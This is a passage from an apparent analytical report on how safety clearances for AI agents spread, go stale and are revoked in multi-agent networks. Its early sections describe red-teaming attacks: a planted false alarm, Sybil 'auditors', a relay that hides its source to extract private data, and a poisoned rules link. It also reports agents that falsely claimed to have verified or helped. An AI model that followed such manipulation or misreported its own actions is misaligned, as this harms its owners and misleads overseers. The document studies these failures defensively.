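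For safety claims, the test protects much better against false alarms than against false clearances. Suppose R makes an unapproved payment in 5% of its dealings, so its true score is 0.95. A liar that reports perfect behaviour is off by only 0.05, and its reports pass unless d is smaller than that. If such reports make up half the observations and all observations count equally, R appears to misbehave 2.5% of the time, half the real rate. C is even less protected, because it has never dealt with R and can compare reports only with its initial opinion.

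### A false alarm on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on the company's internal platform, which hosted over 100 agents. The agents ran on OpenAI models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class, and a timer activated each one every few minutes. They could post, send messages, trade goods and make payments, and they had weeks of history with one another. They also voted on posts and comments, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools.

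In one test, a researcher playing the attacker got a single agent to post a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then prompted a few other agents to vote for the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Other agents invented supporting evidence, including a claim that the accused agent had been trying to find out what it could access. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

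This test is unusually close to the case of R, because the agents were spreading a false alarm about another agent. Limiting each party to one account wouldn't have prevented this, since other people's agents wrote the comments. Weighting reports by reputation might have made it worse, because the attacker was exploiting the good reputation of the agent that posted the warning. The attacker never posted anything, and that agent's owner had neither written nor approved the warning.

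The invented evidence also made it harder to recognise the alarm as a single claim. A reader looking for independent support would have found agents describing their own suspicious encounters, with details that weren't in the original warning.

### Auditors that vouch for one another

In another test, the attacker opened three accounts with official-sounding names, using only ordinary registration. Each account contacted an agent about the same invented audit and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it. Agents that tried to check the story therefore asked the attacker again.

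Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds, then sent back summaries of its private conversations with five other agents. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own instructions. A third reported that it had already completed the verification, although the system logs contained no sign of this.

The attacker wanted private data, but three such accounts could just as easily tell C that R had passed a test. Asking the issuer for confirmation would help C only if C got the issuer's address from a source other than the witnesses.

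A third attack hid its source behind one relay. The attacker asked an intermediary agent to collect information from another agent under a false pretext. The intermediary wrote its own, friendlier request and expanded it into a questionnaire, so nothing in the messages the target received pointed to the attacker. Over five messages, the target gave away its owner's medical schedule and other personal details. The attack involved no safety claim, but a relay that restates a claim about R as its own view would hide the issuer in the same way. Only someone who can see messages across the whole network could trace the claim back to its issuer.

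Agents on the platform also forwarded invented security alerts to their owners. A false alarm can therefore reach people whom the attacker never contacted.

### Agents that resisted

Some agents refused to treat agreement as proof. One told the fake auditors that "a chorus is not a credential". Another began to post frequent warnings about suspicious content, though its instructions included only a general line about protecting its owner's private data.

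A third agent wrote a statement on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and some newcomers adopted its norms before being attacked. The statement gained influence through posts and votes, as the false alarm had, so an operator that slowed every popular post would also slow useful warnings.

Microsoft Research presents these as case studies and gives no rates, so it is unclear what share of agents believed the auditors or how many planted alarms would stop spreading. The case studies also lacked a comparison group without the privacy statement, so the later refusals may have had another cause. They show that these attacks can succeed against agents with long histories and a working reputation system, but not how likely an attack is to succeed.

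### What agents gain from gossip

A platform could avoid these attacks by forbidding agents to discuss one another, but it would also lose true warnings. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reputation and gossip help when agents have reasons to exploit one another. Its 20 agents ran on GPT-4o mini and had different personalities, some selfish and some cooperative. They played the prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, or invested money with one another.

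In the RepuNet system, each agent writes down an opinion of the agents it meets or hears about, scores them from −1 to 1, and decides whom to deal with again. The table shows how often agents cooperated at the end of the experiment, with and without parts of the system.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
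| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points once agents kept opinions from their own dealings. When agents stored no opinions, gossip helped much less than a full reputation system did. Agents that hear about R but keep no lasting record of what they hear may likewise benefit little from hearing it.

About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving experiment was positive. Most of those agents were cooperating, so much of the praise was probably deserved. But if agents also prefer to pass on good news about R, they will repeat clearances more readily than warnings.

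Ren and colleagues asked listeners to rate how credible each piece of gossip was, taking into account the speaker's reputation and how much earlier gossip had seemed unreliable. But they didn't plant any false reports, so their results don't show whether these ratings would catch a liar.

Gossip made a much larger difference in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, where Zhu and colleagues tested the ALIGN system without ever pairing the same two agents twice. Agents running on o4-mini never helped their partners without gossip but helped 98% of the time with it. Gossip also raised the rate from 36% to 99% for GPT-4o mini and from 8% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

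The reason is that gossip gives an agent something to lose. Suppose helping costs the helper c and gives the recipient b, and agents value a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the game has no fixed end, self-interested agents can sustain cooperation through honest gossip when

γ ≥ c/b

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 2, agents can sustain cooperation only if they value the next round at least half as much as the present one. Even then, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because if everyone ignores the gossip, no agent gains by being the first to help.

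Unlike RepuNet, ALIGN was tested against deliberate lies. Zhu and colleagues tested it with the two colluders that praised each other and slandered honest agents, and with agents that could lie about their own conduct. Strong reasoning models mostly continued to help and to report honestly. Some weaker models refused to help but claimed to have helped, and they earned less in the long run.

Replacing the written gossip with a single 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation when agents had no agreed meaning for the numbers. Even with an agreed meaning, several models did worse than with full messages. A bare "safe" or "unsafe" verdict on R would leave out similar context.

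Two colluders are a mild test, though, and neither experiment included a party with hundreds of accounts.

### Lists and promises

An attacker can also capture a reputation record without inventing any witnesses. Shapira and colleagues describe a researcher who persuaded an agent to help write rules for its chat server and to store a link to them in its memory. The researcher could edit the linked document and later added a table of banned members, with accusations against each. When asked to enforce the bans, the agent removed those members, including some other researchers, from the server. It also shared the link with another agent without being told to.

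The table contained accusations against people, but a list of unsafe agents would have the same weakness if agents saved only its address. C might check the list carefully when it first saves the address and still act on a false alarm that somebody adds a month later.

In the same study, the agent that received another agent's warning about a researcher had already moved a file at that researcher's request. It promised to refuse such requests in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this decision in its memory files, so the warning may have had no effect beyond that conversation.

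## Why withdrawn claims keep circulating

The lab's signed clearance of version 1 is still genuine after R's developer releases version 2, which can make payments on its own. But an agent that relies on that clearance is now wrong about R.

The lab can withdraw the clearance, but by then other agents hold copies in messages, memory notes and summaries. The withdrawal has to reach every agent that might act on a copy, and each of those agents has to give it precedence over the copy.

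### Why deleting a claim brings it back

Engineers met this problem in databases long before AI agents existed. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989) deals with a directory that Xerox kept on several hundred servers. Each server regularly picked another at random, compared entries with it and kept the newer version of each. New entries eventually reach every server this way, even if some messages get lost.

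Suppose agents update their lists of clearances by comparing them and copying missing entries, and agent C deletes the clearance for R. The next time C compares lists with agent A, A has an entry for R and C has none. This looks exactly like a new clearance that C hasn't received, so the procedure copies it back to C. The clearance returns unless all the agents delete it at once.

Demers and colleagues solved this by replacing a deleted entry with a "death certificate", a dated marker that spreads like any other entry and replaces any older copy it reaches. If the lab clears R again, the new clearance has a later date than the death certificate, so it isn't replaced.

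Language-model agents could easily defeat a rule that ranks newer records above older ones. Suppose a lab clears system R in March and withdraws the clearance in May. In June, agent B writes "R is safe for payments" in its memory, based on the March clearance. A program that dates the note to June will rank it above the May withdrawal. A program may also fail to recognise that "use R for purchasing" depends on the withdrawn clearance. Relaying agents can reduce both problems by attaching the lab's original text, with its date and an identifying number, to the claims they pass on.

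Nobody running the Xerox servers had a reason to issue a false death certificate, but a rival of R might issue one to make other agents avoid R. So agents should accept a death certificate only if the issuer of the original claim has signed it.

### Discarding death certificates too early

Death certificates, the records that cancel withdrawn claims, take up space, so a network might discard them after a fixed time, such as 30 days. Suppose agent D goes offline in April with a copy of R's clearance. The lab withdraws the clearance in May, and the other agents discard the death certificate in June. When D returns in July, nothing cancels its copy, and the clearance spreads through the network again.

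Storage is much cheaper now than in the 1980s, but an agent's memory summary is still short. Keeping "the lab cleared R" in the summary and dropping "the lab withdrew this in May" has the same effect as discarding a death certificate, the record that prevents old copies of a deleted database item from spreading again.

Demers and colleagues proposed that most servers discard a death certificate after the fixed time while a few, chosen at random, keep a dormant copy for much longer. If an old entry reaches one of these few servers, that server sends the death certificate round again. If four servers keep copies, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four will have failed permanently by the time half of all servers have. Demers and colleagues estimated that this would extend the directory's record of deletions from 30 days to several years without using more space.

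The scheme can collapse in a very large network. Updates take longer to reach every server as the network grows, and in a large enough network, servers discard death certificates before the certificates have spread everywhere. Old entries then keep reactivating the dormant copies, which adds traffic and slows updates further. The time that every server keeps a death certificate therefore has to grow with the network.

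Some agents may never hear of a withdrawal if others stop passing it on too soon. In a simulation with 1,000 servers, each server stopped spreading an update after contacting a set number of servers that already had it. The share of servers that never received the update was 18% when that number was one and 0.12% when it was five.

Regular comparisons between agents reach those that missed the withdrawal, and they work much faster if uninformed agents ask for news than if they wait for it. Suppose 10% of agents haven't heard about the withdrawal, and every agent contacts one other at random per round. If agents ask for news, the uninformed share falls to 1% after one round and 0.01% after two. If informed agents send the news instead, it falls to about 4.1% and then 1.6%.

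### How long an expiring claim stays wrong

An expiry date ends a claim without anyone having to send a message. It also works if nobody notices that R has changed, whereas the lab can withdraw a clearance only once it knows about version 2. However, a clearance can be wrong for some time before it expires.

Suppose a clearance is valid for d days, and changes that would make it false occur at a constant average rate of λ per day. If the first change comes after t days, the clearance stays usable for another d − t days although it is wrong. Averaged over all clearances, including those that expire before R changes, the stale time is

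d − (1 − e^(−λd)) / λ

The subtracted term is the average time the clearance is true. The table gives the results if R changes this way once every 30 days on average.

| Valid for | Chance that R changes before expiry | Average stale time | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 24 minutes | 2% |
| 7 days | 21% | 0.8 days | 11% |
| 30 days | 63% | 11.0 days | 37% |
| 90 days | 95% | 61.5 days | 68% |

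With the thirty-day expiry in Mittal's example of an honest advertisement, C would therefore rely on a false clearance more than a third of the time. When the expiry period d is short, the stale time per clearance is roughly λd²/2, so halving the period cuts it to about a quarter. The lab then has to issue twice as many clearances, so the share of time C holds a stale one falls by about half.

These figures assume that the lab checks R again at each renewal. If it renews the clearance from an old test, the expiry date gives no protection. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, addressed this problem for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), it voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029, and to cut the time for which an issuer can reuse an earlier check of who controls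 a site's name from 398 days to 10. Under the new limits, the check behind a certificate is therefore at most 57 days old when the certificate expires.

The forum argues that a certificate describes the facts at one moment and becomes less likely to be accurate as time passes. This applies at least as well to a test of an AI agent, because the agent may change more often than a website's ownership does.

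### Lists of withdrawn claims

Issuers sometimes have to withdraw a web certificate early, for example because someone has stolen the site's private key. One method is to publish a signed list of all withdrawn certificates that haven't yet expired. Expired ones can come off the list, since browsers reject them anyway. Death certificates for safety claims could follow the same rule, so an agent would need to keep one only until the original claim expires.

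Geoff Huston's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (APNIC, 2026) includes a list of revoked certificates from Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer. A browser could keep using that list for nine days, although Let's Encrypt published a newer one about a day later. If a lab published similar lists of withdrawn clearances, a lying relay could give C a genuine list from just before R's clearance was withdrawn, and C would have no reason to doubt it until it expired.

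Nine days is still a large improvement on a long expiry period. In the example above, a 90-day clearance that becomes false has an average of about 65 days left before it expires.

### Asking the issuer every time

While loading a page, a browser can also use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the issuer whether the site's certificate has been revoked. At the start of 2025, Let's Encrypt was answering about 340 billion of these requests a month. It shut the service down that August, mainly because it could see from each request which website somebody was visiting (Aas 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). A lab that answered similar requests about R would learn which firms were about to deal with R.

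The answer may also be out of date, because issuers prepare OCSP answers in advance. One example in APNIC's article remained usable for a week. An answer of "good" means only that the issuer hasn't withdrawn a certificate with that number, and the issuer may never have issued one. Similarly, an agent that asks a lab whether it has withdrawn R's clearance could get a reassuring answer about a clearance that never existed. The agent would do better to ask for the current clearance.

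Revocation checking is weakest when the browser gets no answer. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* distinguishes "hard fail", in which the browser then treats the certificate as invalid, from "soft fail", in which it treats the certificate as valid. Browsers chose soft fail because the check often fails for innocent reasons. A hotel's wifi network, for example, may block every site except its login page until the guest logs in.

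But an attacker who can intercept a connection to a website can usually block the check as well. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by Google's Adam Langley, compares soft fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A relay between C and the lab could similarly block C's check by dropping the question or the lab's reply. If C then went ahead with R, the withdrawal would have no effect.

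Langley announced that Chrome would stop checking online whether certificates had been withdrawn and instead get a list of withdrawn certificates through its regular updates. An attacker would then have to block the updates continuously from the moment of withdrawal, not just during the attack. But according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the list covers only about 1% of withdrawn certificates, while Firefox's compressed list covers all of them and updates every 12 hours.

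Huston's test didn't support this. He obtained a certificate for his own site, withdrew it the same day and confirmed that it was on the issuer's list of withdrawn certificates. After 48 hours, Firefox, Chrome and Safari all still accepted it. He tested only one certificate, so the result doesn't show how often Firefox's list fails, and he didn't find out why it failed in this case.

### Who has to be reachable

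The table compares the three methods for C, which holds an old clearance for R.

| Method | Who must be reachable | What a relay gains by suppressing the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Nobody when C decides; the issuer at each renewal | Nothing, since the claim ends without a message |
| Revocation list | A source of current lists, before C's copy runs out | Time until C's list runs out, or until the claim expires if C carries on without a current list |
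| Asking the issuer | The issuer, at every decision | Time until the claim expires if C carries on without an answer; otherwise it can only block R |

If C refuses to proceed without an answer, it is protected from a false clearance, but any relay that drops answers, or a breakdown at the lab, can shut out every safe agent. Web engineers have a partial remedy called stapling, in which the website fetches a recent signed answer from the issuer and presents it with the certificate. R could similarly present a statement from the lab, less than a day old, that R's clearance still stands. If C requires this statement, a relay gains nothing by dropping it, and the lab can be offline for a few hours without disrupting anyone.

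This has much the same effect as a very short expiry period. Web certificates are moving toward shorter periods, and Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last 160 hours. One reason, according to McPherrin (2026) in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, is that revocation is "an unreliable system". Huston is less impressed by Let's Encrypt's plan to cut its standard period from 90 days to 45, because attackers need only minutes. An agent can also empty an account in minutes, so a short period makes C less likely to rely on a stale clearance but doesn't limit the damage if it does.

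Delegation between agents makes withdrawal harder. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) finds that when agents pass permissions to one another, checks at each level of delegation take longer as the chain gets deeper. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares withdrawing permissions to keeping copies of the same data consistent across several processors. According to that paper, the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls withdrawal "largely unsolved" for permissions that agents narrow and pass on while offline.

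An agent should also record how recent its information is. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed design for a network of agents, recommends that each verification result include the source of the status, when it was observed and how fresh it is. Without the observation time, B could check R's status on Monday and tell C on Friday that it had "verified" R, and C would not know the check was four days old. If every relaying agent measured a claim's age from when it received the claim, the claim might never expire.

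### When the source of a false claim stops

Expiry dates and death certificates work on records that software can recognise, but agents also repeat claims in ordinary prose. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* measured how long agents keep repeating a claim after its source has stopped making it. The researchers invented 540 false claims, such as that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan in 2022. They also built a small simulated web with 1,618 real background pages, none of which mentioned the false claims.

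Each trial had five honest agents and one fabricator. The fabricator started by sending its neighbours a message and publishing an article in support of the claim. In each of the next ten rounds, every agent searched the web, read its top three results and its neighbours' messages, and checked its private memory. It then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain, and updated its memory. Honest agents that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which others could find in the next round.

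In one trial, an agent running on GPT-5.5 was uncertain about the wristband at first because only one article mentioned it. A round later, its top three results were that article and two by other honest agents that had believed it. A neighbour had also accepted the claim. These four apparent sources all traced back to the fabricator, but they convinced the agent, which then published its own article.

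The table shows how often agents accepted the claims when asked directly, with no other information, and how often they accepted them after ten rounds. The ten-round figures are averages over three network shapes. The shape made little difference for most models.

| Model | Asked directly | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
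| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

The fabricator here ran on the same model as the honest agents. In a test with 100 of the claims, it ran on the small Qwen3-8B instead, and Claude Opus 5 agents accepted only 10%. The quality of the false articles may therefore matter a good deal.

More plausible claims spread further. Across four Qwen models, agents accepted 97.8% of the most plausible claims and 82.4% of the impossible ones. They also accepted claims about commerce more often than claims about mathematics, perhaps because new products appear all the time. New agent versions and test results also appear all the time, so a false safety clearance is probably more like a claim about commerce than one about mathematics.

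To test whether false claims would persist without their source, the researchers silenced the fabricator from round 5 and followed the honest agents to round 10, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Acceptance changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. Letting the fabricator continue would have added at most 2.6 points, so by round 5 it was almost unnecessary. Both models are small, and five rounds are too few to tell how long the claims would have lasted.

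The articles were probably the main reason the claims kept circulating. In a separate test with an active fabricator, Qwen3-8B agents that could only search the web accepted 85.0% of claims, while agents with only messages and memory accepted 29.8%. Acceptance was still 83.1% when honest agents published nothing, so the fabricator's own articles were enough to keep it high.

A lab that stops mentioning R's clearance but leaves its old report online is in the same position as the silenced fabricator. R's case may be harder in one respect, because the old report is genuine and C would find nothing suspicious in it. But C can compare the version in the report with the version R is running, a check the agents in the experiment didn't have.

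### Which corrections worked

The researchers then tried four remedies with Qwen3-8B, again silencing the fabricator at round 5. Two were in place from the start: a reminder to judge independently, and labels that marked the background pages as official. The other two came after round 5: a single article refuting the claim, and a platform notice telling every honest agent that a review had found the claim false.

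| Remedy | Agents accepting at the end | Claims that all five accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Official labels | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Refuting article | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Notice to every agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

Corrections that addressed the particular claim worked much better than general advice, which had little effect. Agents could miss the refuting article because the search results had only three places and up to 30 other articles supported the claim. The notice went directly to every agent. For R, this suggests that a lab should send its withdrawal to known holders of the clearance as well as posting it on its website.

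More than a quarter of agents still accepted the claim after the correction notice. The notice left the false articles and the agents' memories in place, whereas a death certificate would have removed them. The experiment didn't test removal, but since the articles had so much influence, removing or marking them might well have worked better than adding a correction. The result comes from one small model, and stronger models might respond more to an official correction.

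Searching again did little to correct agents' mistakes. After the ten rounds of an ordinary trial, the researchers asked agents for three recommendations, such as three wristbands. GPT-5.5 agents included the invented item in 35.5% of their answers without a new search, and in 30.1% when they searched the web again first. C would also gain little from a second search if it returned the old clearances again.

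### Conclusions that outlive the claim

Correcting a claim in an agent's memory doesn't correct what the agent has already inferred from it. C may have noted that R is cleared and then, in a separate note, concluded that the firm no longer needs a human to approve purchases. The second note doesn't mention the clearance, so it can remain in memory after the clearance is withdrawn.

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured how outdated conclusions affect agents after the underlying fact has been corrected. Agents answered 90.7% of 462 questions correctly when an outdated conclusion remained in memory, and 99.6% when it was removed. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the errors. The later a correction came, the more conclusions the agents had built on the error, and the less it helped to correct only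 the original fact.

A corrected error can also come back. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory wrongly placed it in a bathroom and recorded an empty pot as containing an unknown substance. When the agent observed that it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty, it corrected the location but not the pot's contents. A later update made the location wrong again.

Claims often lapse without any announcement. R's release notes might list "automatic payments" without referring to the lab's test, and C would have to work out that the clearance no longer applies. *STALE* (2026) tests this kind of inference with 400 scenarios in which new information invalidates a memory without contradicting it outright. The scenarios cover everyday topics, not safety claims.

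### Tracing why an agent still holds a belief

To withdraw a conclusion along with the claim behind it, an agent needs a record of what each belief rests on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*. Whereas Xie and colleagues' record tracks claims as they pass between agents, this one describes an agent's own beliefs. By a belief, Li and colleagues mean a stored commitment that guides what the agent does. Each has five parts:

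- how strongly the agent holds it
- how uncertain the agent is
- a trace of the evidence for it
- how reliable the source is
- how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation, for example through emotional framing.

A component called the Cognitive Firewall checks each proposed change before the agent stores it. It blocks large changes that rely on a vulnerable belief and have little evidence. The system gives agreement among several agents less weight if they share a source, offer little evidence, seem to be coordinating or all belong to one cluster.

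If C recorded what each of its beliefs depended on, an operator could trace its continued trust in R back to the lab's test of version 1. When the lab withdrew its result, software could find every belief that depended on it, including the note about human approval. This would work only if C recorded these dependencies correctly when it formed the beliefs, because an explanation that a language model writes afterwards might leave out the test.

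The firewall alone wouldn't catch R's old clearance, because the clearance has good evidence from a reliable source. It might even block the correction if an urgent warning about version 2 arrived without details and looked like manipulation.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype on other problems. In 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, it reduced unsafe results from 67.9% to 8.2% and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 attacks on agents' tools and memory, it reduced how often the agent chose the attacker's tool from 6.5% to zero. The checks stopped some bad information on arrival in these tests, but the tests didn't include claims that were true when the agent accepted them. The five parts of a belief don't include a date, so C would have to store the version and expiry date in the evidence trace for software to drop the clearance at the right time.

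## When a receiver should act on a relayed claim

Before C decides whether to connect R to the firm's account, several agents may have told it that R is safe. C rarely knows whether those agents tested R, copied one another or passed on outdated information. It can still estimate how strongly their agreement supports the claim, and whether that support is enough to act on given what the firm could lose.

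### How much each witness adds

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. If C thinks R is three times as likely to be safe as unsafe, the odds are 3 to 1. New evidence changes them as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if R is safe) / P(evidence if R is unsafe)

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. An agent that clears everyone has a ratio of 1, so its clearance does not change the odds.

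Suppose C starts at even odds that R is safe, and each witness says "safe" with probability 0.8 if R is safe and 0.2 if it isn't. One "safe" report then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If three witnesses all say "safe" and err independently, their ratios multiply and the odds reach 64 to 1. If two of them copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1, because the copies add no evidence.

C often can't tell which case it is in. If it sees an even chance that all the witnesses copied one source, the odds after n unanimous clearances are

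(0.8ⁿ + 0.8) / (0.2ⁿ + 0.2)

| Unanimous clearances | Odds if independent | Odds if copied | Odds at an even chance of copying | Chance that they are copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 64 | 4 | 6.3 | 66% |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 6.0 | 71% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4 | 5.6 | 75% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4 | 4.5 | 90% |

From the fourth witness on, each additional witness who agrees makes C less confident. Ten independent witnesses would all clear a safe agent only 11% of the time, but ten copies always agree, so a long run of agreement suggests copying.

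A dissenting witness can therefore strengthen the case for R. Four clearances and one alarm give odds of 64 to 1, compared with 5.6 to 1 for five clearances, because copied reports would all agree. This holds only if either all the reports are copies or none are. A liar who knew that C reasoned this way could also add a fake dissenter.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. They took eyewitness error rates from experiments and assumed that one line-up in a hundred is so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses could make guilt 95% certain. Even with one biased line-up in 10,000, ten unanimous identifications were weaker evidence than three. They see the same logic in the Sanhedrin's rule that a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him.

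### What the firm could lose

If a safe R would bring the firm a benefit B and an unsafe R would do harm H, connecting R pays on average when

odds that R is safe > H / B

Suppose a safe R would save the firm $100 and an unsafe R would cost it $2,000. C then needs odds above 20 to 1 that R is safe. Two independent clearances give only 16 to 1, but three are enough. With an even chance of copying, the odds never exceed 6.3 to 1. Once the chance of copying exceeds about 11%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the odds above 20 to 1.

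The starting odds matter just as much. If nine in ten agents on a platform are safe, C's odds start at 9 to 1, and a single clearance raises them to 36 to 1.

The same figures can be used to work out how much a further check is worth. After three clearances that may be copies, R is 86% likely to be safe, but C should still refuse it. A conclusive check would let C use R whenever it was safe, which is worth $86 on average. If the odds that R is safe were 64 to 1, C would use R even without a check, and the check would be worth at most $31, the average loss it would prevent.

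### Why alarms may need less support

C needs three independent clearances to raise the odds of safety above 20 to 1, which brings them to 64 to 1. One equally reliable alarm then lowers them to 16 to 1, so C should disconnect R. C needs less evidence to act on "unsafe" than on "safe" because a false clearance loses the firm twenty times as much as a false alarm.

It also gives a rival an easy way to get R excluded. C can allow for this by treating alarms as weaker evidence. If half the agents that could raise an alarm are saboteurs that would raise one regardless, an alarm divides the odds by 1.5 instead of 4. C would then keep using R after two alarms and stop after a third, provided the three senders are not Sybil identities. But C would also need true warnings from three senders before it stopped using R, so saboteurs do some harm even when C discounts their alarms.

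*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) models a similar choice for five validators that are each right 70% of the time when honest. If any one of them can block an action, the system is well protected against missed faults, but a single compromised or overcautious validator can halt all work. No single policy withstood both attacks meant to let faults through and attacks meant to halt work. Even five honest, independent validators would unanimously pass a safe agent only 17% of the time.

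The paper still defends the strict rule on the grounds that a wrongful block is visible. Work stops and a human receives the validator's name and reasons, whereas nobody notices a wrongful pass. C could treat alarms similarly by suspending R's payments for an hour while the sender produces evidence. That limits what a saboteur gains, though repeated alarms could keep R suspended.

A relayed claim has greater consequences when it triggers an automatic response. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes circuit breakers that cancel an agent's permissions along the whole delegation chain if its reputation suddenly drops. Such a breaker would act quickly on a true warning about version 2, but a saboteur who could lower R's reputation score would also trip it.

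### Witnesses that share a source

Witnesses that all heard about R from one hub only repeat what the hub said. The evidence is slightly stronger when each witness has read the lab's test report, because the witnesses may correct one another's misreadings, though not mistakes in the test itself.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) tested a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. For an estimate from one reading, the range contained the true figure 94% of the time. Pooling 32 readings of the same memo as if they were independent narrowed the range so much that it contained the true figure only 26% of the time. When the same method pooled 16 readings of 16 separate memos, the range contained the true figure 93% of the time.

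If the errors of m witnesses have correlation ρ, the witnesses are worth this many independent ones:

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

The model tended to misread a memo the same way each time. Bara's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.81 between readings, so 32 readings provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The same problem should arise with safety clearances, even though a clearance is a verdict and revenue is a number, because agents also read and summarise test reports.

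### Witnesses that run on similar models

Agents with no common source can still make the same mistakes because their models are alike. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no panel, however large, would be equivalent to more than 2.6.

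All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges would have been right on 99.99%. An accuracy of 90.9% gives odds of about 10 to 1, half of what C needs. Kohli scored the models against the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included items that divide people, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Still, the panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges on all four datasets tested.

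Choosing witnesses from different model families helps less than one might hope. If two witnesses each wrongly clear a share p of unsafe agents, both do so with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models in pairs on true and false claims. Under one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activations, errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If the same correlations applied to C's witnesses, two clearances would be worth about 7.1 to 1 from one family and 8.4 to 1 from two, compared with 16 to 1 if the errors were independent. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely differed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. C may gain more from a more accurate second witness than from one in a different family.

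However, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

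Averages over pairs can also understate how often every witness is wrong at once, which is the case that matters most to C. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a calculation from all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small sample.

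Asking one witness repeatedly adds very little. When GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer to a hard science question in at least 80% of 50 attempts, that answer was still wrong 48% of the time, according to Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*

None of these models was judging another agent's safety. Witnesses that run real tests on R might make less correlated errors than models answering questions. Witnesses that only read R's description of itself could well make more correlated ones. Without better evidence, C could adopt the cautious default in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which allows for the possibility that validators from one model family fail together as if they were a single validator.

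### Validators that follow every rule

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) examines how shared errors affect voting systems. In its example, several validators review a request to give a service account write access to a live system. Each validator signs its vote correctly, answers on time and sends the same vote to everyone. They all follow the voting protocol, yet they approve a request that breaches a boundary the system was meant to keep.

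He and Yu add two quantities to the usual count of f liars. One is the number of rule-following validators that might wrongly endorse the same bad request, here w. The other is the number that might fail to endorse a good one, u. Each is a limit that holds except with a small probability that the operator chooses. If n validators vote, a threshold of q endorsements keeps out false clearances and still lets true ones through when

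f + w < q ≤ n − f − u

With ten validators, one liar, w = 3 and u = 3, a threshold of five or six works. If the validators share a model and w rises to 6, the threshold must be at least eight to stop false clearances and at most six to let true ones through, so no threshold works.

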